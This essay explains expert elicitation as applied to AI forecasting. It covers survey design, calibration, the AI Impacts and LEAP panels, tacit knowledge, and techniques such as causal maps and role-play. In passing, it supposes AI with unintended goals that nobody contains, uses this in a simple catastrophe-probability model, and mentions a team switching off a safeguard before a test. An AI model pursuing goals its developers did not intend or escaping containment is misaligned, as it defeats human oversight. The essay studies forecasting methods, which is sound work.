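# Expert elicitation about AI futures: what it reveals about knowledge, values and false consensus

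## What expert elicitation is and why it is used for AI futures

Expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities, from specialists on questions where data are scarce. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, adds that the judgments should be carefully reasoned and that the experts should stay within their own field. The method predates concern about advanced AI. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list public health, civil aviation safety and earthquake resistance among its uses. A version of it also supported decisions on Montserrat during an eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018. AI researchers and policy analysts now use it to estimate when machines will match people at most kinds of work, how much an AI system helps an attacker, and how likely a catastrophe is.

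Expert elicitation resembles several more familiar ways of questioning people, such as polling. A pollster wants to know what a population thinks, so the sample has to mirror that population and any sincere answer can be treated as correct. In an elicitation, the experts' answers are used as evidence about the world, and that evidence may be faulty. This is why a panel can be far smaller than a poll's sample. *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* (Bolger and Wright, 2016) mentions one common method in which there is little to gain from having more than ten or twelve people.

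In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Nobody picks the traders for what they know or asks for their reasons. The event also has to be one that a referee can settle, soon enough that people will tie up their money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that was largely drafted by language models and checked by humans, describes another problem. A market on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) needs concrete criteria, which narrow the target and so probably make the forecast date earlier.

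Experts can also meet as a committee and agree on a view. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the usual problems: juniors defer to seniors, a forceful person dominates, and the group drifts towards a view that everyone can accept. Bolger and Wright add that groups spend their time on what all the members already know and neglect what only one of them knows, which undermines the reason for consulting several experts.

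### The steps

Protocols count their steps differently. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, have seven; Bolger and Wright have four broad stages. Most of them come down to something like this:

1. Choose the experts. The organisers look for people who know the subject, and preferably not all the same parts of it.
2. Word the questions. "Will AI cause serious harm?" has to become a question with a date, a threshold and some way of telling afterwards whether the thing happened.
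3. Obtain the judgments. Each expert gives probabilities or ranges, ideally in private and with reasons.
4. Let the experts interact. They may meet under a facilitator or, in a Delphi study, see the panel's anonymous answers and revise their own.
5. Combine the judgments, by a formula or by having the group settle on one answer. Some organisers prefer to leave the spread as it is.
6. Check the experts against questions with known answers, or against events as they come in.

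Before any of this, Knol and colleagues ask whether expert judgment can help with the kind of uncertainty involved. Organisers of AI surveys have often started with the questionnaire, collected the replies and reported a median, leaving out the interaction and the checking.

There is little evidence for particular ways of carrying out each step of an elicitation. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available options and found that, for almost all of them, existing recommendations lacked adequate empirical support. A protocol lets outsiders see how the organisers got their numbers, but each study has to show whether it also makes those numbers better.

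### From Delphi to the AI panels

RAND developed Delphi, one of the first formal methods of expert elicitation, during the Cold War, and its earliest use was military. *The Delphi Technique* dates it to the early 1950s, while the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* dates it to the late 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, two of its developers, Dalkey and Helmer (1963), wrote that its purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases the answers drew markedly closer together from round to round. In *Delphi Assessment*, the RAND critic Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

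For Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of accident risks at American nuclear power plants, his team documented each step of the expert assessments so that other scientists could review them. The record showed how far apart the experts were, which raised the question of whom to believe. In a 1991 book, Roger Cooke proposed testing experts on seed questions, to which the organisers know the answer or soon will, and giving more weight to those who did well. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning that their stated uncertainty fitted the true answers tolerably well.

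AI researchers had meanwhile been polling one another. Around 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. The most common answer, chosen by 25%, was more than fifty years, while 17% said twenty. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover", about half thought it negligible and most of the others substantial.

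Müller and Bostrom (2016), who dug out Michie's poll, ran a more careful one in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They received 170 replies to 549 invitations, but response rates varied widely between groups. Of those invited from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% replied, against 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers. As a result, 72 of the 170 replies came from conference-goers already committed to general AI. Their median year for a 50% chance was 2040, compared with 2050 among the most-cited AI authors.

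Later, larger surveys asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, a harder target than Müller and Bostrom's. The median answer was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. A thirteen-year shift in about a year could mean that researchers were learning quickly from what they saw, or that nobody had held the earlier estimate very firmly. One-off surveys are poor at distinguishing between these explanations, which is a good argument for a standing panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and published its first results in November 2025.

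### Why AI futures invite the method

When long records exist and the conditions that produced them are fairly stable, a statistician can extrapolate and has little need of an expert panel. Bolger and Wright describe how judgment replaces extrapolation as the horizon lengthens, data become scarce or the environment changes. Any one of these is enough, and a new technology can make judgment necessary even over a short horizon. All three apply to AI. No one has a data set of past arrivals of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues count four leading laboratories that released major models within 25 days in late 2025, so even good measurements quickly become outdated.

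Governments also have to act in the meantime. A minister deciding whether to require safety tests can't wait twenty years to find out if the tests were necessary. Knol and colleagues defend elicitation as a temporary summary of limited knowledge, on which governments can base provisional policy until better research exists. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, likewise treats it as an addition to other evidence, and in his slides on the subject warns against using it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

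None of this shows that the experts know the answer. Morgan distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does, and data are lacking in both cases. Bolger and Wright think the quality of an uncertainty judgment depends largely on whether people can learn the task and whether it resembles the expert's daily work. AI questions vary widely in both respects. A security specialist asked which steps of an intrusion an AI system would speed up is answering a question close to their daily work, but an AI researcher asked for the year of human-level AI has never had the chance to learn from mistakes on that question.

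### What an answer can contain

Suppose a security expert calls a 1% yearly risk of a large AI-enabled cyberattack "unacceptable". That remark has at least three parts.

Some of it is knowledge she can state. She can name past incidents and describe what current AI systems do in tests, and a colleague can look these up and dispute them. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which she has learned from practice but can't fully put into words. If asked why she said 1% and not 0.3%, she may have little to offer beyond years of watching attacks succeed and fail. Elicitation can still capture this knowledge because, as Bolger and Wright note, she only has to state the conclusion of her thinking. But her answer can also include tacit assumptions that may be false. For example, if everyone in her field assumes that a large attack needs a skilled human team, she may never think to mention it.

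"Unacceptable" is a value judgment. It depends on how she weighs the damage against the benefits of AI, and on who would bear each.

Confusing how large a risk is with how much risk is acceptable does real harm when there are several experts. Say the first expert puts the risk at 1% and would tolerate up to 0.1%. A second puts it at only 0.05% but would tolerate no more than 0.01%. A third also puts it at 1% but would tolerate 2%, given what AI might do for medicine. If asked whether the risk is acceptable, the first two would say no and the third would say yes. But the first two differ twentyfold in their estimates of the risk, while the first and third give the same estimate. The first two have an empirical disagreement, a difference about what is or will be the case, which evidence could in principle settle. More data on cyberattacks wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the first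 and third, because it is normative, a difference about what is good, acceptable or owed.

Survey designers don't always separate forecasts from value judgments. Müller and Bostrom asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity in the long run, and respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 31% on average. Respondents had to predict what would happen and judge how good or bad it would be, and we can't tell from the 31% how much each contributed. Values can also influence factual estimates, before anyone calls an outcome good or bad. Knol and colleagues give the example of extrapolating tumour data from high doses to low ones, where several assumptions are defensible and scientists with different values may choose different ones.

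### Degrees of belief, calibration and overconfidence

The 1% probability of an attack can be understood as a person's degree of belief, a view of probability that O'Hagan traces back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The attack will either happen or not, but an expert who gives it a 1% probability regards odds of 99 to 1 against it as fair. Two experts with different information can give different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake.

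Some experts' probabilities are still more trustworthy than others'. An expert is well calibrated if about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance happen, and the same holds for her 30%s and 80%s. Poorly calibrated experts are usually overconfident. If an expert gives 95% ranges for twenty quantities, about one range should miss the true value. O'Hagan reports studies in which as few as 65% of such ranges contained the true value, or seven misses in twenty. He is cautious about blaming overconfidence, since researchers may have picked quantities that were interesting because they were surprising. He also notes that experts who fear the consequences of a miss sometimes give ranges that are too wide.

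In one experiment, he asked course participants how much time they would allow for a taxi ride to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some had to give a time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups began at around 90 minutes. This was a single small sample, but if the result holds up, people often take "95%" to mean little more than "very likely".

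Checking calibration requires many questions with known outcomes, and these don't exist for rare disasters. If the yearly risk of the cyberattack is 1%, the probability of ten years without an attack is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the risk is 5%, the probability is still about 60%. Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.5. By the tenth year, AI would also be very different from the technology the experts had in mind when they made their estimates.

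### Agreement from knowledge and agreement from error

When there is little to check forecasts against, the weight that agreement among experts deserves depends on whether they relied on separate evidence. Suppose ten experts all put the risk near 1%. If each worked from a different source, such as incident records, tests of AI systems or estimates of what criminals can afford, their agreement is strong evidence. If all ten read the same evaluation report, they share one piece of evidence, and any mistake in it affects all ten answers. The ten numbers look identical in both cases. Averaging them cancels errors peculiar to each person, but a shared error remains. Bolger and Wright think this kind of dependence is common, since experts in a field share training and rules of thumb as well as knowledge.

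AI forecasting may already contain an example of false consensus. Müller and Bostrom knew before their survey that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their respondents in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 27 or 28 years, and the median from 2023 was 24 years. But Sarma and colleagues caution that the pattern comes from a limited set of predictions, and the 2022 median of 38 years doesn't fit it. We can't tell from the medians alone whether the respondents of 2013 and 2023 were reading real signs of progress or shared a habit of placing human-level AI a comfortable distance away.

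## Choosing the experts and wording the questions

Nobody is an expert on the arrival of human-level AI in the way a volcanologist is an expert on eruptions, so organisers have to rely on people who know about only part of the question.

Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and which problems have recently become easier. Economists know how long firms take to adopt a new technology, and security practitioners know what usually stops an attacker. Risk specialists have thought longest about catastrophes, but people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely seldom make a career of studying it, so a panel of risk specialists will probably lean towards concern. Some organisers also invite superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. They are practised at turning evidence into probabilities, though that skill may not carry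 over to questions about 2040.

Knowing one part of the subject well doesn't help much with the others. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn that the machine-learning researchers they surveyed may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the researchers most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs, ahead of science, healthcare and management. They could be right, but people also tend to see the hard parts of their own job more clearly than those of other people's jobs.

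*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports a survey of how national security staff weigh AI's risks, including loss of control, against the strategic need to deploy it. Their views on this trade-off matter because they help to make it. But they have no obvious advantage over a well-read outsider in judging how likely a loss of control is.

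### Who gets invited and who replies

The most transparent way to recruit experts is from a publication list. AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and late 2024. In the last two rounds it wrote to every author it could reach who had published in the previous year or so at six leading venues. Outsiders can check such a list, and it depends little on the organisers' opinion of who is worth hearing, but it leaves out researchers who don't publish. Staff at the leading AI companies see new models first, but AI Impacts thinks the fourth survey probably under-represents them because their companies publish less and less at these venues, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

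Organisers can find experts through referrals, but experts are likely to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Self-nomination brings in people who already care about the subject. Some organisers mix these methods, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that used direct invitations, referrals, self-nomination and targeted outreach.

Self-selection can greatly skew survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard, using a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, while the AI researchers' median in the earlier survey was 5%. We can't attribute the whole gap to self-selection, because the audience weren't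 AI researchers, the wording differed slightly and two years had passed. Still, people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are a poor guide to what people in general think.

A good list of experts doesn't prevent self-selection, because the people on it still decide whether to reply. In 2023 AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

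In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders to bring in people with no special interest in the topic. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, so responses from campaigners can't explain the result.

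That last check is good evidence but not conclusive, because among researchers who have barely thought about the subject, those who reply may still differ from those who delete the email. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, and they make up about 7.5% of the people invited. The true share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondent would have given 5% or more, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but only assumptions about the non-respondents can narrow the range. People who drop out halfway are a much smaller problem. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and AI Impacts calculates that the median would stay at 5% even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people in the sample.

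Organisers can correct for uneven response rates across characteristics they can look up. AI Impacts found that women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84%. People with Asian degrees also expected human-level AI about eleven years earlier than the rest. An analyst can give answers from underrepresented groups extra weight until the sample matches the list. Weighting doesn't work for opinions, since nobody can look up what a researcher who didn't reply thinks. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve responded, two of whom said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research. Weighting also can't account for company researchers who were never on the list.

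### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has asked in two ways when machines will outperform people at everything. Some respondents give dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others give dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts asks both groups to consider what is feasible, regardless of adoption.

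| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates in the first two rows come from Grace and colleagues, and those in the third come from Portfolio. In 2016 the date for every task was 2061, and the gap was again more than sixty years.

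On a natural reading, these gaps shouldn't exist. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a specific job such as surgery may make full automation seem harder than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

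If the gap is mostly a matter of wording, neither date better represents what AI researchers believe. Many of them probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever the question brought to their attention. The medians in the first survey look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports them as a 10% chance of full automation in 50 years, a 50% chance in 100 years and a 90% chance in 200 years. It still matters which date newspapers report, because a civil servant starting work now could expect to be in office in 2042 but not in 2098.

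The fourth survey has the same difficulty. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents were split almost evenly on the pace of AI development: 34% would be most optimistic about the next five years if it were faster, 34% if it were slower and 29% if it stayed the same. Most respondents (72%) wanted more research on AI safety.

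### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varies how it asks about timing. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each. In the fixed-years form, they see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each.

Either way, the analysts end up with three points per person. They fit a gamma distribution to these points, giving a smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Then they average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The 2023 survey's figure of 2047 was calculated this way, although people often mistake it for the median researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. For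 example, if someone's last answer gives HLMI a 30% chance within 50 years, the analysts have to take her 50% year from the part of the curve beyond that answer, where the shape depends heavily on the kind of curve they chose.

The two forms give different results, though they should agree. In 2023, respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who named probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057. The dates on the fixed-years form may act as hints, since a respondent who sees "50 years" could take that as a sensible span to think about. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, and give them equal weight.

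Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any single date, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. Even the later of the two dates from 2023 was 34 years away, compared with a combined estimate of 37 years in the 2022 survey, and wording can't explain that shift.

Small probabilities are even more sensitive to the form of the question. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. Another group first read about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because it has seen the effect only once and because someone who means 0.0001% but wants to write a whole number would enter 0 or 1, which doesn't explain why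 so many people answered 5. The second point is a good one, but it doesn't show which format comes closer to what people believe, or whether most people have a stable belief about such a number.

Round numbers can also make a small change look large. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the fourth survey, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When many people answer 5% or 10%, the median can double if just a few of them switch from one to the other.

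The answers also depend on whether respondents rate a list of worries or name their own. In the fourth survey, 46% said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio contrasts this with a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be true, because a person can rate a listed risk as very worrying but never bring it up unprompted.

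### LEAP and the 23%

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the aim is to find out what these groups believe about AI and why. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, so that the institute can compare them with the experts. The public often expects less than the experts do. The experts forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The panel reached its eighth wave in April and May 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

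Most LEAP questions concern events that someone can later check, but one in the first survey gave panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Because no one can measure whether the world matches a description like that, the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The organisers can eventually look up the answer and reward accurate forecasts. On average, panelists predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

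In November 2025, Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure she will win.

To see how the two quantities come apart, let *p* be a panelist's probability that 2030 really will fit the rapid scenario best. Let *a* be the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it does, and *b* the share she expects to choose it if it doesn't. Then:

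expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

This equals *p* if *a* is 100% and *b* is zero, in other words if she expects the whole panel to recognise what has happened. Otherwise an answer of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs:

- Anna gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. Her expected share is 23%.
- Ben is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of his colleagues to call it rapid anyway. His expected share is also 23%, though he thinks rapid progress has no chance.
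- Carla gives it a 50% chance. She expects 46% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it if it doesn't, which again makes 23%.

The panel is unlikely to be unanimous in 2030, because its members disagreed about 2025. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, said in the discussion that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard thought the same scenario described something close to human-level AI.

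Even a unanimous panel wouldn't remove the problem. Bouchard imagines asking what share of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that a certain volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to either 0% or 100%. Someone who gives an eruption a 49% chance might sensibly answer 0%, because that is the more likely outcome, and someone who gives it 51% might answer 100%. Their answers would match their probabilities only if they averaged over the possible futures, and the question doesn't include that instruction.

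Murphy defended the original presentation, citing research on questions settled by a group's later judgment. It was correct in one sense, since the expected share equals the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", but few readers would have understood the 23% that way. By 2 December 2025 the institute had revised the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard gives much of the credit for the revision to titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who pressed the same point. The gap between the original figure and the panelists' real probabilities is unknown because the institute didn't ask for those probabilities.

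Bouchard's other complaint, that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, is harder to settle. In that scenario, AI already does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists had no option for a near standstill, and seeing so much progress labeled "slow" may have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the question was never meant to explore extremes. Panelists who expected slower progress could therefore still answer, but the scenarios may have influenced what they expected. Giving a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios and comparing the answers would test this.

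### What a good question needs

A good question has a clear resolution. LEAP panelists also forecast whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or higher and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Most of this gap must come from different expectations about AI, because the question leaves little room for different readings. By contrast, panelists who agreed about the future could still have given different answers about the three scenarios because they disagreed about what AI can do today.

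A question should also ask for one quantity at a time. AI Impacts combined "human extinction" with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's prospects. It acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% or 10% refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters, and news reports tend to shorten the phrase to "extinction". Two separate questions would have avoided this but made the survey longer.

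Experts who agree can appear to disagree if a question doesn't state its conditions. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. One question asked for the probability that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. A panelist might answer 20% but think the condition has only a 10% chance of being met, which makes the chance of both happening 2%. If the question left out the condition, one expert with these views might report 20% and another with the same views might report 2%. AI Impacts may have had a similar problem when it told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues undisturbed.

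Organisers can find some of these faults before the survey goes out by interviewing a few people as they fill it in. AI Impacts has test respondents say aloud what they think each question means and how they are answering it. This takes little time and finds misreadings that a question's writer would be unlikely to spot, but it doesn't find all of them. The 2023 survey asked how much AI progress would have been lost over the previous decade with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

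## Turning tacit knowledge into estimates

A respondent can fully understand a question and still be unable to explain her answer. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, thought this was normal for skilled people, because "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and she may ride just as well with a completely wrong theory about it.

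A rider watches the road and relies on many small movements without noticing them. Polanyi thought she would lose the ability to ride if she turned her whole attention to those movements. Similarly, doctors learn to recognise a disease, and taxonomists a species of insect, by practising under a teacher, and a textbook can't replace that practice. Polanyi also describes an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which those were. An organiser who discards a forecast because the expert gives a poor reason for it may therefore lose good information.

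In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people leave unsaid for no deep reason, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realize the other person needs to be told. Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and much of what they needed was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks both kinds could in principle be made explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and he sees no way at present of making it explicit. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging whether an imperfect loaf is good enough depends on what people in that society accept.

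Organisers can obtain relational knowledge with a questionnaire if they know what to ask. A tester at an AI company may not mention that her team switched off a safeguard before a test, because everyone she works with already knows. A questionnaire covers only what its writer thought of, so an open conversation is more likely to bring out such details.

AI forecasts rarely require bodily skill, but they can draw on trained recognition, which Polanyi considered its intellectual counterpart. A security specialist may read the log of an AI system's attempted break-in and feel that it nearly succeeded. A questionnaire can record her estimate of 70% but not how she reached it.

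Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to elicit. For example, members of a profession judge whether a safety test is "adequate" by shared standards that they don't state. They can easily answer a question about adequate tests, but an outsider may misunderstand their answers. Organisers probably have to spend time among the experts to learn such standards.

### Getting at the reasons

Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, points out that surveys show what people think but not why. Several techniques are meant to recover the reasons, but they all depend on experts being able to express at least part of their thinking in words or actions. Bolger and Wright say that researchers still need to find out when collecting this material improves judgments.

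In a think-aloud interview, the expert works on a concrete task, such as judging the log of that attempted break-in, and says whatever comes to mind as she goes. The recording shows what she noticed and in what order, including details she wouldn't have thought to write down. But talking about a judgment can disturb it, much as the cyclist rides worse when she thinks about her movements. Like the people in the shock experiment, the expert may also sincerely name clues she didn't use. The interviewer can check for this by changing a clue. If the expert says the attack would have failed because the AI system ran out of time, she should give a higher probability of success when she sees a similar log with more time left.

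Written rationales take much less effort. Each expert adds a few sentences justifying her number, which is feasible even for a panel of hundreds. Other people can then dispute her arguments, which they can't do if she gives only a number. But experts often write the rationale afterwards to defend a number they had already chosen. Two experts may give nearly the same rationale for estimates of 2% and 20%, in which case neither has written down the reason they differ.

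Experts can also express their beliefs in a diagram. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes using such diagrams to find early warning signs of a major advance in AI, called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Experts list milestones on the way to the advance, then draw an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A allows progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with any bottleneck that a later advance can't get round.

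Cremer and Whittlestone want the questions to stay close to each expert's own work. They would ask machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, rather than for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, and ask psychologists which human abilities machines still lack. They would then turn each limitation into a milestone. To map how AI could help someone manipulate an election, they suggest interviewing people who run online influence campaigns, who know what limits their work. If one of them said that voters leave a conversation once they realise they are talking to a bot, more convincing language would go on the map as a milestone.

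Cremer and Whittlestone tried out the format using earlier interviews with 25 experts from computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields about what AI still lacked. One canary on their map was a system's ability to form abstract, cleanly separated representations of its input. They supposed that this ability underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other skills. But they drew the arrows without the experts, so we can't infer from the map what a panel would have concluded. Language models have since become good at grammar and much of mathematics, and researchers could test this part of the map by looking for such representations inside them.

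A causal map can look more definite than the knowledge behind it. A poorly understood milestone may contain several smaller ones, and adding a few arrows can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. Experts may also draw more arrows in the areas they know best, which would make those areas look more important than they are. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a vote when a group can't agree on an arrow, which produces a single map but hides the disagreement unless the organisers also publish the votes.

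They acknowledge that a mistaken canary could waste people's attention, and that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers where to work. They defend the method because the realistic alternative is for individual scholars to guess, which they expect to go wrong more often. That seems plausible, but as they say, only trials can show how accurate the method is.

A project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk adds probabilities to a causal map by linking hypotheses about AI in a computer model that calculates the likelihood of various disasters. In a much simpler model, a catastrophe might require three things: AI surpasses human abilities by 2050, its developers fail to give it the goals they intended, and nobody manages to contain it. Suppose one expert gives these steps probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. The product is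 2%. Another expert answers 50%, 40% and 60%, which makes 12%. If the organisers had asked only for the total, the two experts would have seemed to disagree about AI risk in general, when they disagree only about containment.

The multiplication is useful only if both experts accept the structure. Someone who expects a catastrophe to come about differently, for example through deliberate misuse, can't express this by changing any of the three numbers. Experts may also use the same word for different things, so the project's researchers put off asking for probabilities and began with an exercise called pile sorting. The interviewer gives an expert cards with terms from AI safety, and the expert sorts them into groups, adds any that are missing and explains her choices. The groups and the interviewer's notes show how she understands the terms, and comparing several experts shows where their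 concepts differ. When the researchers described the exercise, they had tried it only among themselves and hadn't found a clear way to present the results without a long discussion.

Role-play puts experts in a situation and lets them act. An organiser might write a scenario in which a company discovers, two weeks before a rival's launch, that its own new model can break into banks. Players take the parts of the company's director, the rival and a regulator, and respond to one another's moves. The organiser records their decisions, which sometimes include strategies nobody had thought of beforehand. A former official might write on a form that the regulator would step in, but realise when she plays the regulator that it could do nothing legally binding within two weeks.

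Role-play is perhaps the best of these techniques for drawing out collective knowledge, because players show what they regard as normal or outrageous when they react to each other. Avin thinks realistic role-play deserves more attention, and this conclusion led to the development of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI futures. He warns that gaps in players' knowledge can slow or derail the discussion, and that much depends on the available expertise and the facilitator's skill. A game also doesn't produce a probability. Each session follows one path out of many, and players with nothing at stake may take risks they would avoid in office.

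### From a hunch to a range

After all this, an expert may still have only a feeling that the answer is "about twenty, maybe a lot more". A four-step interval question can turn that feeling into numbers. Suppose the organisers want to know how many companies in a country will report a break-in next year that was carried out largely by AI. They ask:

1. What is the lowest number you find plausible? She says 10.
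2. What is the highest? She says 40.
3. What is your best guess? She says 20.
4. How confident are you that the true number will be between your lowest and highest? She says 60%.

The expert gives a low and a high number first so that she considers reasons for each before settling on a best guess. Someone who starts with the best guess may just add a little on either side. She also chooses her own level of confidence, which is probably easier than producing a range to fit a percentage chosen by someone else. O'Hagan's taxi experiment suggests that people use such percentages loosely.

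Other experts will choose other levels of confidence, so the organisers have to bring all the ranges to a common level, such as 90%, before they can compare them. The simplest way is to stretch each range in proportion. Going from 60% to 90% means multiplying by 90/60, or 1.5, so both ends move to one and a half times their distance from the best guess:

- lower end: 20 − (20 − 10) × 1.5 = 5
- upper end: 20 + (40 − 20) × 1.5 = 50

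Her range of 10 to 40 at 60% confidence becomes 5 to 50 at 90%.
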